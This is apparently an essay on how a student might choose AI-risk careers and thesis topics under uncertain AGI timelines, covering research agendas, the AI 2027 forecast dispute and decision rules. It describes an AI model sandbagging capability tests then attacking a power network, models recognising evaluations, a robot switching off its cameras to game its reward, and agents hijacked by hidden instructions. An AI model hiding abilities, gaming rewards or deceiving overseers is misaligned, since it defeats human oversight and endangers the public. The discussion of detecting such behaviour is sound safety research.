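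Students have to choose a field before anyone knows whether the forecast is right, and they can't tell from enrolment figures. Suppose enrolment in computing falls because students are afraid of AI. If the fear is exaggerated, those who enrol anyway may graduate into a shortage of programmers, like the engineers who enrolled in year 4. If AI is replacing junior programmers, the same fall in enrolment is the right response and no shortage will follow.

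### How far this applies to existential-risk work

A surplus or shortage of workers is less likely to correct itself in existential-risk work than in engineering. When there are too many engineers, salaries fall and students notice. In existential-risk work, pay depends mostly on what governments and donors spend, not on how much danger remains. The world could badly need more people working on engineered pandemics while nobody offers them a job. Advisers could also keep recommending a field after it has filled up, because the danger that justified the advice hasn't shrunk.

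Donors can also create a boom like the one NASA started. Someone who began a doctorate in 2021 because FTX's founders had billions to give away would have seen that money disappear a year later, with most of the degree still ahead. The student should be similarly careful about the large increase in AI safety funding expected for 2026, which is good evidence about jobs next year but of very little use for predicting jobs in 2032.

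A surplus of people does less harm if the extra ones are still useful. Under the logarithmic returns described earlier, one more worker always adds something, but adds less as the field grows. Suppose 3,000 people work on AI risk now and the field grows by 10–25% a year, as MacAskill and Taylor estimated. When someone who starts a six-year doctorate now finishes it, the field will have between 5,300 and 11,400 people. One more worker would then add between about a half and a quarter of what one adds today, if the danger and the worker's ability stay the same.

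This is a reason to take the policy job first, since she then only has to predict the size of the field next month. It is also a reason to ask any supervisor or employer how many people are training for the same specialty. A thesis that 50 others are writing would need a better justification than one on a question nobody else has the background to study. Lawsen makes the opposing point that a field full of beginners needs experienced supervisors.

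Radiology is a useful warning against inferring which jobs will disappear from what AI can do. Even if the student expects AI to outdo human researchers by 2029, she should still ask which parts of the policy job ministers or courts would allow it to do. But radiology's survival is poor evidence about transformative AI, because radiologists in 2016–2026 mostly faced programs that each did one small part of their job. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that complex jobs survive as long as AI can't do all of their tasks, but he explicitly made an exception for the arrival of AGI.

 

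Existential-risk forecasts also differ from Hinton's because people who act on them may prevent the predicted disaster. Medical students could not change how well AI reads scans by avoiding radiology. But people who train to work on AI risk hope to make the disaster less likely, and if enough people train because of a forecast, they could prove it wrong.

This makes the advice very hard to judge afterwards. Anyone can count radiologists in 2026 and see that Hinton's advice was bad. Suppose instead that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 10%, and that thousands of people retrain and lower it to 8%. With or without their work, the most likely result is that no catastrophe happens. Critics could then say that the danger was never real, and the people who retrained could say that they had averted it, but the outcome wouldn't prove either claim.

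The student would have to look for smaller results she can check, such as whether an AI company adopted a safeguard she worked on and whether a similar company without it had more accidents. She could also check whether other people were about to propose the same safeguard, which becomes more likely as more people read the same advice.

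## How risk scenarios are turned into research agendas

If the student chooses the doctorate, she will need a narrower thesis subject than "preventing an AI catastrophe". It should be a question that she could answer in a few years and whose answer somebody could use. She might find one by describing how a disaster would happen, listing its causes and looking for a point where better knowledge would have prevented it. She also needs a way to tell whether she is making progress, since she can't wait to see whether the disaster occurs.

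### An AI system that hides what it can do

Suppose an AI company tests a new system for dangerous abilities, finds none and releases it. The system had recognised the tests and done badly on purpose, which researchers call "sandbagging". A few months later, it uses one of its hidden abilities to break into a power company's network.

For this scenario to happen, the system had to have the dangerous ability and be able to tell a test from ordinary use, and the company had to trust the test result. Better knowledge would have helped most just before the release, when the company or a regulator could still have stopped it. The student could therefore ask whether testers can find an ability that a system is hiding.

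To measure progress, one team could train 20 models that each hide a different ability unless they receive a password. A second team would look for the abilities without knowing what they are. If it found 8 of the 20 this year and 15 out of a new set of 20 next year, in the same amount of time, its methods would probably have improved. But a model trained to hide an ability may be easier to catch than one that learned to do so by itself, so the score could make the methods look better than they are.

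The scenario has some basis in fact. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report from Singapore's AI safety institute, warns that some models have begun to recognise when they are being tested, which makes the results harder to trust. A policy student could start from the same scenario and ask who outside the company should have the right to run such tests and how much access to the system they would need.

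### A pathogen that nobody is looking for

In a pandemic scenario, an attacker makes a new pathogen using advice from an AI system and DNA from a commercial supplier, then releases it in a large city. By the time doctors notice an unusual illness, travellers have carried it to several countries.

Singapore AISI recommends research on several of the earlier steps. Developers could keep weapons-related material out of their models' training data, researchers could measure how much a model helps an attacker, and suppliers could screen DNA orders. If these measures fail, the next opportunity is to detect the outbreak early. The student could then study how far a pathogen would spread before a wastewater monitoring network detected it, if nobody knew in advance what to look for.

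She could try this on stored samples from the weeks before doctors recognised a past outbreak, without telling the analysts which samples those were. She would score the analysts by the share of people who had caught the disease by the time they raised the alarm. If infections double every five days, raising it at 1 in 1,000 people instead of 1 in 100 gains about 17 days, because a tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings. She would also have to count false alarms, because analysts who raised the alarm every week would catch every outbreak early but would be ignored.

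Which of these steps she should work on depends on her expertise as well as the scenario. A machine-learning student could probably do more about training data, and an epidemiologist more about wastewater.

### Early methods for choosing AI research

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) examines how 29 directions for technical AI research could affect existential risk. Critch and Krueger knew of no earlier technical agenda that discussed existential risk explicitly and at length. For each direction, they describe a scenario in which the research could help, give examples of existing work to build on, and consider how the research could make things worse.

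The scenarios concern "prepotent" AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as humanity has and that nobody could then stop. Developers might release such a system without realising how powerful it is, or that people could not survive its effects. Thieves might release it, or a developer might do so despite knowing the danger. Rival teams might also fail to coordinate.

One of the 29 directions is transparency, which means making an AI system's inner workings easier to inspect. This could help developers recognise a dangerous system before they release it, and researchers had already built tools for visualising neural networks. But developers might train a system to give explanations that people find convincing, which would train it to deceive them when it has made a mistake.

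Critch and Krueger also separate the effects of doing research from the effects of using it. Learning how one person can safely direct one AI system should help researchers who later study many people and many systems. But the same discovery could do harm if companies sell it to millions of customers before anyone understands how the systems will interact.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, designed a worksheet of 15 questions that a researcher can fill in for a single paper. The first eight are about how the work might make future AI safer. The researcher writes down which dangers it reduces directly, which background causes it affects (such as the cost of safety features), and a future situation in which it could prevent a sudden, large loss of life. She then ticks a box for each of four warning signs:

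- The findings are fragile, for example because nobody has tried them on leading models.
- No practical system is ever likely to do the task much better than people.
- The method depends heavily on human experts or human reliability.
- Using the method would make AI systems less capable or less profitable.

Six more questions are about whether the work also speeds up general capabilities, and the last is open-ended. This matters because a more capable model often does better on safety tests but is also more useful to an attacker. Suppose a method raises the share of unusual inputs that a system detects from 70% to 80%. If the system's score on general tests doesn't change, the method has clearly helped. If that score also rises from 60% to 75%, the researcher should ask whether any model with a score of 75% would have detected 80% of the unusual inputs without the method.

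One completed example covers adversarial training, in which researchers train an image classifier on pictures altered to fool it. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that a powerful AI system with a badly chosen goal would look for flaws in that goal much as an attacker looks for flaws in a classifier, so methods for resisting attackers might also help with such a system. Adversarial training easily passes the capabilities check because it makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures and more expensive to train. It also gets a tick for the fourth warning sign, because these drawbacks may deter companies from using it.

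Someone studying sandbagging might object that she needs models capable of it, so some safety research depends on progress in capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected safety problems don't depend on such progress, and that safety researchers can use whatever capabilities other people develop. That is a good answer for a doctoral student. But the worksheet's check is less precise than it looks, because the general goals that count as a warning include reasoning, planning, helpfulness and following clear instructions, which would cover most research on language models. According to the worksheet's instructions, though, no single answer is decisive.

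They also warn against requiring every project to show a direct path to averting a disaster. Accidents in complex systems usually have several causes, and a better-staffed safety team could prevent failures nobody had described. The student could therefore defend a useful project that fits neither of her two scenarios.

### What experts put first in 2025 and 2026

A researcher could make a reasonable case for working on dozens of topics and still not know where to start. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate technical topics in their own areas of expertise from a list of 105, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated a topic's importance by how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, that solving its main problems would greatly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They rated its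 tractability by how strongly they agreed that $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied each topic's average importance by its average tractability.

The table gives the top four topics and the sixth, which the most people rated.

| Topic | Importance | Tractability | Product | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
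| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| Finding hidden abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |

The top topic would have come third if one of the three people who rated its importance had given it a 4 instead of a 5, so the order of the first few topics means very little. The product also leaves out neglectedness. The rating for hidden abilities is more useful to the student because 16 people rated the topic, and on average they agreed that it was both important and tractable. One respondent warned that finding abilities nobody suspects may be much harder than finding ones researchers already have in mind.

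The top topic might also fail the capabilities check. Another respondent worried that learning to predict new abilities would help developers produce them, and suggested funding independent and academic researchers to do the work.

Singapore AISI used a different process, which ended in agreement rather than a ranking. A small team drafted a list of priorities from existing reports, then revised it after comments from a steering committee and more than 100 participants from 13 countries. The participants, who met in May 2026, included academics and staff of AI companies and government institutes. The final report covers seven policy areas, from cyber attacks and child safety to loss of control over AI. This process can show that very different people all consider a topic worthwhile, but it doesn't establish which one the student should put first. An idea that only a few participants liked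 would probably have been dropped.

Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a similar meeting 13 months earlier. The new edition adds a fourth main area, societal resilience, because the past year's incidents showed that prevention alone was not enough. It also gives more weight to models that anyone can download and modify, which by common benchmarks are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Someone finishing a thesis in 2032 can expect several more changes of this size before then.

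*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that ranked dangers rather than research topics. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks using the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. They rated dangerous capabilities as one of the two most severe risks, with an estimated 21.5% chance of catastrophe within five years if organisations carried on as they were. Competition between developers and between states was rated about as severe overall, with a 16.6% chance.

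A catastrophe here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or similarly severe damage to something like democracy. That threshold is far below extinction, since COVID-19 cost the United States about 160 times that much money, so a student who counts only extinction can't use the 21.5% figure. The experts also rated each risk again, assuming people take practical steps to reduce it. Five risks still had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, including dangerous capabilities, AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, and extreme concentration of power. If known measures would greatly reduce a risk, the world may need people to put them into practice more than it needs further research. Singapore AISI makes a similar point about child sexual abuse material, where the science is fairly mature and the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt it.

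Neither list of research topics covers policy, but the student can't conclude from this that policy research is unimportant. In 2025 MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley that has long warned of extinction from AI, published an agenda for policy research, Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. It describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI: countries build the means to halt development together, the US runs a national project, governments regulate lightly, or rival states deter each other by threatening sabotage. Each raises different research questions. For example, a joint halt, which Barnett and Scher favour, would require a way to check that nobody is secretly training a powerful system.

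The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute starts by drafting a "safety case", a structured argument that a particular AI system is safe, and then looks for the steps that nobody can yet justify. Each gap can become a research question for specialists in existing fields such as complexity theory, even if they have never worked on AI risk.

### If AI changes the world before the main danger arrives

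Most of these agendas assume that people will face the greatest dangers with roughly the governments, companies and tools they have now. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that this may be a mistake, because earlier AI systems could change who holds power, what voters care about and how officials make decisions. A plan that suits today's institutions might then fail even if its author was right about the danger. The table summarises three possible paths.

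| Path | Before AGI | What to work on now |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden leap | AI changes little until a breakthrough quickly leads to superintelligence | Automating safety research; preparing for a coordinated slowdown |
| Economic boom | AI speeds up growth and research, while many people lose their jobs | Rules for AI agents about as able as people; keeping governments effective and power balanced |
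| Changed information | AI becomes part of how people learn, decide and coordinate | Making these tools trustworthy; planning for more ambitious cooperation |

On the first path, the student's sandbagging question is among the top research priorities. On the third, officials might have much better advice by the time the most dangerous systems arrive, and she could do more good now by studying how to tell reliable AI advisers from manipulative ones.

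Forethought also argues for working on the first changes because only people working now can influence them. People in the 2030s can work on later problems, probably with far more staff and with help from AI systems. Predictions about the next few years are also likely to be more accurate.

The main objection is that progress may be too fast for earlier systems to change much, and that the sudden path deserves extra effort because few people would be ready for it. Forethought replies that technology rarely advances in large jumps and that today's systems already seem close to being able to cause major changes. It also replies that people aren't well placed in practice to help on the sudden path. This reply is weaker, because MacAskill and Taylor, writing for the same organisation, thought experienced researchers might have the most leverage if AI arrived by 2027.

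Better tools for understanding the world could also help the wrong people. In an online discussion of the essay, a reader pointed out that a government with early access to such tools could use them to make its power permanent, even without deceiving the public. Lizka, a co-author, agreed that it matters who gets access. A student who accepted the case for working on these tools would therefore have to study both their accuracy and who controls them.

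### The case against starting from scenarios

A scenario written today describes the kind of AI its author knows. In 2020, Critch and Krueger illustrated how poorly people understand AI with a classifier of tiny images that was 86% accurate, but that researchers could fool on 68% of the images by changing a single pixel. A doctoral student who specialised in pixel changes would have needed to learn a lot when language models became dominant. The more general question of whether a system withstands someone trying to misuse it is still current, and Singapore AISI now studies it in the case of hidden instructions that hijack AI agents.

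In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues took most of their examples from an imaginary cleaning robot. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its cameras. They also asked how people could supervise a system when checking everything it does would be impractical. Cleaning robots did not become the main concern, but both problems arise with language models. O'Brien and colleagues recommend funding better methods of supervision within two years.

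MIRI's 2014 agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* by Soares and Fallenstein, has held up less well as a guide to research. It called for mathematical theories of how an ideally rational agent should reason and make decisions. Developers made most of their progress without any such theory, by training large networks on human writing. MIRI has since moved its main effort to policy and public communication. Defenders can reply that MIRI changed course largely because it doubted that technical work would succeed in time, and that the theory could still matter for more advanced systems. But someone who began a thesis on such a theory in 2014 would have found few ways to test the results on the AI systems that developers went on to build.

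MIRI's questions were more general than those about the robot, so generality alone doesn't protect an agenda. Researchers could test ideas about supervision on whatever systems existed at the time, which seems to have helped.

ARCHES has a mixed record. In the 2025 survey, every topic on interactions between several AI systems ranked in the top 30 of 105, which supports the paper's early attention to them. But Critch and Krueger deliberately left out weapons that people might develop with AI's help, which Singapore AISI now considers among the most pressing dangers.

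Working backwards from a disaster can also miss discoveries that nobody planned. In the 1960s, the microbiologist Thomas Brock studied bacteria in Yellowstone's hot springs because he was curious how anything could live there, a project that nobody planning for a pandemic would have chosen. An enzyme from one of those bacteria later made it practical to copy DNA quickly, which is how standard laboratory tests for COVID-19 work.

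Brock's research on hot springs is a strong argument for a society to support research with no obvious use. It is a weaker guide for a student choosing what to work on, because nobody counts the hot-spring studies that produced nothing useful, and Brock's took about two decades to become useful. A student who expects transformative AI in the 2030s may not have that long. Surveys can still undervalue this kind of research. Machine-learning theory came near the bottom of the 2025 rankings, but respondents were judging tractability by what $10 million could achieve in two years.

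A ranking can also lead too many people to choose the same few topics. Under the logarithmic returns described earlier, a topic worth 20% more than another loses its advantage for the next person once it has 20% more people working on it. In a small field, a few readers who follow the ranking can be enough to make the ranking out of date.

Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, argues for narrowing the field, even if that means ignoring some approaches that would have succeeded. His reason is that people lose some time if they wrongly reject a method that would have made AI safe, but may lose everything if they trust one that doesn't work. This is sensible advice for a company deciding whether to release a system. It is much less convincing for a student choosing a thesis, because a method that fails in a university laboratory harms nobody unless someone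 relies on it. Dropping unusual ideas too early could also leave the field with only methods that share the same flaw.

### Which questions to leave to AI systems

By July 2026, according to Singapore AISI, AI developers were using AI to automate major parts of their own safety and oversight work. This gives the student another reason to be careful about her topic, because AI systems might answer her question before she does. Hendrycks and Mazeika had already included a version of this concern in their worksheet. They give a warning tick to a task that no practical system could do much better than people because, they say, future AI might make the work obsolete.

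Suppose that from late 2030, AI systems can do any desk research in a tenth of the time. If the student works on a theoretical question from 2026 to 2032, AI systems could start from nothing in late 2030 and still finish before her, in about seven months. In a waste-water study with four years of sampling and two years of analysis, they would speed up only the analysis. If she starts sampling now, the samples will be ready in 2030 and the analysis will take less than three months. If everyone waits until late 2030 to begin, there will be no results before late 2034.

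The same applies to anything else that AI can't speed up, such as negotiating a treaty or persuading companies to accept outside inspectors. There is also reason to start early on research into how people build AI systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite an estimate, from a report for the US defence department, that about three-quarters of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. A method that arrives after those decisions may be too expensive to add.

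Questions that nobody needs answered for years are better candidates for waiting, especially if the answers are easy to check, as with a mathematical proof that software can verify. On the sudden path, Forethought would leave most preparation for later changes until superintelligent AI exists. This assumes that the AI is trustworthy and that people will still have time to use its advice. Waiting is also riskier for questions about ethics or politics, where a persuasive wrong answer could be hard to recognise. Someone who knows the subject well will still have to judge the answers, so a doctorate could be useful even if AI does most of the later research.

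People can't safely leave the sandbagging question to AI systems that might be sandbagging. An AI system doing the research could hide the best ways to detect its own hidden abilities, or report that it had found nothing. Singapore AISI therefore prioritizes verifying that AI systems supervising other AI are trustworthy. If the student plans to use AI for most of her thesis, she needs at least a partial answer to the sandbagging question before she begins.

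## Choosing when the probabilities cannot be trusted

The student's choices of job, training and thesis topic have all depended on how likely transformative AI is to arrive by a given date. She may decide that nobody's estimate is good enough to plan a career around. People argued about this in 2025, after *AI 2027* reached a wide audience and some readers began to change their lives because of it.

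### The dispute over AI 2027

A computational physicist who writes online as titotal checked the timeline model that Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published alongside their story. The model estimates when AI companies will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

The simpler version of the model starts from the length of task, in human working time, that AI systems complete 80% of the time. The modellers put this at 15 minutes in 2025. They gave roughly a 40% chance to a curve on which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings, in months, is then:

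4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1

This never exceeds 45 months, however large n is. So on this curve, AI systems could do tasks of infinite length within four years of the start, whatever length they could handle initially. When someone changed the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, though its median date was 2035.

titotal found other problems. The modellers assumed that AI tools speed up AI research by a growing amount. Run backwards, their formula implies that progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, although one of them had estimated that AI tools had made it only 3–30% faster. In the version they preferred, they fitted a curve to scores on a test of research engineering, but then entered their own, quite different dates into the simulation. A graph that the team had shared widely did not come from the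 model at all.

There were also only 11 data points, and titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, that matched about equally well. By 2030, one curve reached infinity, while the other had AI systems doing tasks that take a few months. titotal concluded that people should not base life decisions on a model like this, and should look for plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI.

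Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He agreed that the graph was misleading, withdrew one of the arguments for the accelerating curve and awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes. But he still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility. A newer version of the model had median dates of 2029 and 2030, with a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. He put the chance above 10% without the accelerating curve. He argued that nobody can forecast AGI from data alone, called the model the least bad one available and invited others to build a better one. He also conceded that setting so many numbers by judgement was a reason to distrust the results.

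titotal seems right about the model, and the student should give up any confidence she got from its graphs. She would still have the opinions of some well-informed people who expect AI to advance quickly. A bad argument for an early date isn't evidence for a late one, though, and titotal deliberately offered no alternative forecast.

### Whether it is safer to do nothing

Someone who works on AI governance published a reply that accepted much of the technical criticism but rejected the advice. In a quick search, the writer had found people who were acting on such forecasts. Some had moved into AI safety, and others had put off having children, starting a doctorate or buying a house. Some were saving more, while others were saving less and donating the money.

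The reply argues that these are reasonable precautions. Extreme uncertainty about AI includes a real chance of AGI within most people's lifetimes, so people who do nothing about it may have a less robust plan than those who changed careers. Staying in the same job is also a bet that the world will stay much as it is. Most of the changes are also reversible. For example, a computer science student who drops out to work at an AI safety nonprofit will probably be fine if AGI takes decades.

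That is a good answer to anyone who treats carrying on as the neutral choice. But some of these changes are much harder to reverse than others. A couple who rent for three more years can still buy a house, perhaps at a higher price. A woman who puts off having children from 36 to 41 may find that she can't have them, and a forecast that nobody can check is a poor reason to take that risk.

The reply's strongest point is about policy work, where there may be no plan that suits every timeline. If AGI is a few years away, someone might do best by joining a state government or working with the current administration. If it is 30 years away, they might do better to build expertise in a company or a federal agency. A compromise could leave them badly placed either way. Even by the reply's account, though, acting too early might be especially harmful in policy, where people who raise a false alarm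 lose credibility.

A law can sometimes be robust even if a career choice can't. Rules that make AI companies test their products and report accidents could reduce present harms, such as chatbots encouraging teenagers' suicidal thoughts, and might also help with more dangerous systems later. The student could spend her career working on such rules, but she would still have to decide whether to start now or study first.

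### Three plans and three rules

The table gives invented payoffs for three plans, in units of good done over a career. "Early" means that transformative AI arrives before she would finish the doctorate in 2032, "late" means later in her career, and "never" means not during it. The third plan is a general civil service job from which she could move into AI work.

| Plan | Early (20%) | Late (50%) | Never (30%) | Expected value | Worst case | Largest regret |
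|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy job | 10 | 6 | 3 | 5.9 | 3 | **4** |
| Doctorate | 1 | 10 | 5 | **6.7** | 1 | 9 |
| General civil service job | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | **4** | 6 |

The doctorate has the highest expected value. If the student doesn't trust the probabilities, she could ignore them and choose the plan with the best worst case. That plan is the general civil service job, which always does at least 4 units of good.

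She could also use minimax regret, a rule the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. Regret is the difference between what a plan achieves in a scenario and what the best plan would have achieved there. If AI arrives early, the doctorate does 1 unit of good and the policy job would have done 10, so the doctorate's regret is 9. Under this rule, she would choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. That is the policy job, whose largest regret is 4, in the late scenario.

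Each rule therefore recommends a different plan, and a small change in one payoff can change which plan a rule recommends. Suppose her early years in the policy job are more useful in the late scenario than she thought, and the payoff there is 8 instead of 6. The policy job's expected value then rises to 6.9, above the doctorate's. She is unlikely to know any of these payoffs to within 2 units.

She may not need exact probabilities, though. With the original payoffs, and with late arrival still five-thirds as likely as never, the policy job has the higher expected value whenever the chance of early arrival is above about 27%. She only has to decide whether it is, but informed people disagree. Ord's estimate of about 20% within five years slightly favours the doctorate. In the July 2026 80,000 Hours interview *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, he reports that Kokotajlo's median is still about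 four years away, which clearly favours the job.

Ord also worries that many forecasters estimate when people *could* build such systems, and would not consider their forecasts wrong if a moratorium delayed the systems. The student needs to know when the systems will exist, because she can keep working until then.

### Ord's warning about regret

Ord thinks it is a mistake to choose the plan that minimises regret instead of the one that does the most good. He thinks people dread spending years on a project that AI suddenly makes obsolete because they would feel foolish. But a plan can fail and still have been the best choice at the time. For example, writing a book that has only a one-in-five chance of coming too late can be the best choice even if the book does come too late.

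The table illustrates his point. The student would feel foolish if AI arrived in the fourth year of her doctorate, but there is an 80% chance that the doctorate will be the best of her three plans. If she multiplied each regret by its probability and added up the results for each plan, the doctorate would have the lowest total, 1.8, compared with 2.6 for the policy job and 4.0 for the civil service job. This total is her *expected* regret, and minimising it always gives the same answer as maximising expected value. Minimising regret can give a different answer only if she looks at the largest regret and ignores how likely it is.

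Minimax regret is also odd in that adding a plan she would never choose can change which of her other plans it favours. Suppose she is also offered medical research worth 14 units if transformative AI never arrives and nothing otherwise. This option has the lowest expected value and the poorest worst case, and its largest regret is 10. But it raises the policy job's largest regret to 11, because in the "never" scenario she could now have done 14 units instead of 3. The doctorate's largest regret is still 9, so minimax regret now favours the doctorate over the policy job, although neither plan has changed.

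These are good reasons not to decide by minimax regret. But Ord's alternative requires probabilities, and the student may not have any she trusts. If reasonable probabilities fall on both sides of the 27% threshold, maximising expected impact doesn't settle the choice. She could then choose based on personal fit, or look for a better plan than the three in the table.

She can also be more cautious about her own welfare than about her impact on the world. If two plans would save the same number of lives on average, she seems to have little reason to prefer the one that saves a moderate number for certain. But losing all her savings would hurt her much more than doubling them would help her. She can therefore reasonably set minimums for her income, health and family life, and then choose the plan with the highest expected impact among those that meet them.

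### Testing a plan until it breaks

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, developed a method for cases in which people can't agree on probabilities. They described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), and it is now known as robust decision making. Analysts start with a plan instead of a forecast:

1. They list what the decision-maker can choose, what nobody knows and what would count as success.
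2. They use a computer model to try the plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures.
3. They look for the conditions that the failures have in common.
4. They change the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again.

A water agency in Southern California tried this with RAND. Its plan did badly in futures where rainfall declined, less rain soaked into the ground, and climate change cut the supply of imported water more than expected. The agency could then compare ways of strengthening the plan without first agreeing on how likely a drier climate was. The options included measures that it would adopt only if shortages began.

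The student can do a rough version by hand. Suppose she wants to do at least 4 units of good in every scenario. The doctorate falls short only if AI arrives early, so she could look for ways to raise its payoff in that scenario. She might choose a university that allows a leave of absence, keep in touch with the policy office and spend part of each summer working there. If that raised the early payoff from 1 to 5 but slowed her thesis enough to cut the late payoff from 10 to 9, the doctorate would have an expected value of 7.0 and a worst case of 5. It would then beat both jobs on both measures, though the policy job would still have the smallest maximum regret.

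Finding a better plan is the most useful part of the method for her. The testing is less reliable than it was for the water agency, which could calculate how much water a reservoir would hold after a dry decade. She can't model her career that way. The method also doesn't identify which futures to include. If she never thinks of one in which universities lose most of their funding, her improved doctorate will look more robust than it is.

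### What it is worth to keep options open

Another response to uncertainty is to delay the parts of a decision that are hardest to undo. The table gives an upper limit on what this could be worth. If the student knew which scenario was coming before she chose, she would pick the best plan each time and do 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5 units of good on average, 1.8 more than the original doctorate's 6.7. A year or two of waiting won't tell her everything, so she should give up less than 1.8 units to keep all three plans open.

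An option is worth keeping only if the student might learn something that would make her use it. A deferred university place is useful if she will know more about AI, or about her own abilities, before it expires, but a second degree taken just in case probably isn't. She already knows roughly what she wants to achieve. She doesn't know when AI will arrive, and many extra options might be useless at any date. Her situation therefore doesn't fit the argument that one reader of Ord's *Broad Timelines* made for keeping as many options as possible. The reader cited a paper by Alex Turner and took it to show that this is best when the future goal is random.

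Waiting can also close off options for other people. Forethought notes that putting off work for a late arrival sometimes has drawbacks, and that starting some of it now is often useful. If everyone keeps their options open until 2032, nobody will have spent the previous six years building the institutions that a late arrival might require.

### Why a community can hedge and one person can't

The general civil service job does not have the highest expected value in the table under any probabilities, even though it looks like the cautious choice. Its weakness is easier to see if we imagine ten students who could either all take that job or split up, with four taking AI policy jobs and six doing doctorates.

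| Group's choice | Early | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten general civil service jobs | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Four AI policy jobs and six doctorates | 46 | 84 | 42 |

The group that specialises does more good whatever happens. A single student can't copy this by spending 40% of her week in a policy job and 60% on a doctorate, because she would probably do both badly. She could choose at random, but she would still end up with one plan, and it might turn out to be the wrong one.

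Ord recommends this kind of specialisation. He compares governments to a town near a volcano where experts disagree about whether an eruption is one year away or ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts soon, and should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, but not every engineer has to work on both. In his view, people go wrong when they treat one date as certain, or when everyone makes the same bet.

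The best split between preparing for early and late arrival depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose early arrival has a 20% chance and late arrival has a 50% chance. Suppose also that early work helps only if arrival is early, but matters twice as much in that scenario as late work does in the late one. Multiplying probability by importance gives weights of 0.4 for early work and 0.5 for late work. If everyone chose the work with the larger weight, nobody would be ready for early arrival. With logarithmic returns, the community should divide its people in proportion to the weights, with about 44% on early work and 56% on late work.

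An individual should compare the actual split with that one. If 70% of people are already working on early arrival, the next person would add 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 by joining them, but 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 by working on late arrival, almost three times as much. But nobody seems to know the actual split. Ord suspects that AI safety specialists are betting on an early date, but admits that he can't see everything they do. A reader disagreed, arguing that much policy research is based on the unstated assumption that there will be decades to act on it, and that too few people are trying to delay dangerous AI.

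Funders are in the best position to find out, because they can count the projects they pay for and ask which arrival date each one assumes. They can also divide their money among different worldviews. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, described this approach in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). If a funder finds several sets of values and beliefs plausible, it sets aside a substantial budget for each instead of giving everything to whichever looks slightly better. Part of the reason is diminishing returns. Karnofsky also thought that a funder would learn more and could change direction more easily later if it already had staff and contacts in several fields.

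Specialising can leave individuals worse off even when the group as a whole has prepared sensibly. If AI arrives early, the six students with unfinished doctorates may have little to show for their work. Funders who want people to take such risks could pay for a year of retraining afterwards, or offer grants that people can defer or interrupt. Without such support, people with savings will find it much easier to take a risky place in the portfolio than people without.

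An organisation that recommends the best plan under its favourite forecast to all its readers may accidentally turn a portfolio of thousands of separate decisions into one bet. It could instead say how many people it thinks should prepare for each scenario, and direct readers to different scenarios according to their skills and age. It should also check whether one bet could damage another. For example, a failed campaign about 2028 could discredit the people preparing for 2035.

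The student still doesn't have to take whichever place is empty, because she can't be sure that nine others will coordinate with her, and she may be much better at one kind of work. Once she has protected the minimum she needs to live on, she can choose one plan and do it well rather than try to cover every scenario herself.

### When to change the plan

If the student enrols in the doctorate, she needs to know what would make her leave it for policy work. She can use the 27% line as a test. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will arrive early. She chooses a sign to watch for, such as several AI companies letting AI systems run month-long research projects without human help by the end of 2028. She thinks this has a 60% chance of happening if AI will arrive early and a 20% chance if it won't. Her estimate of early arrival would then rise to 43%, well above the line, if the sign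 appears, and fall to 11% if it doesn't.

Most news is much weaker evidence than that. A sign with a 30% chance of appearing if AI will arrive early and a 25% chance otherwise would raise her estimate only from 20% to 23%. New records on AI tests are often this weak. Ord told 80,000 Hours that people once thought chess was the last ability machines would need to master, then found there were more. She could also ignore most changes in other people's forecasts. Kokotajlo has moved his estimates later and then earlier again since *AI 2027* appeared, and someone who changed plans each time might have left a doctorate just as he changed his mind.

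Other signs concern the plan itself:

- Her supervisor leaves, or the university stops allowing leaves of absence.
- AI systems can answer her research question before she does.
- Many more people than she expected start working on the same topic.
- The policy office offers her a job with real influence over a decision that it will make soon.
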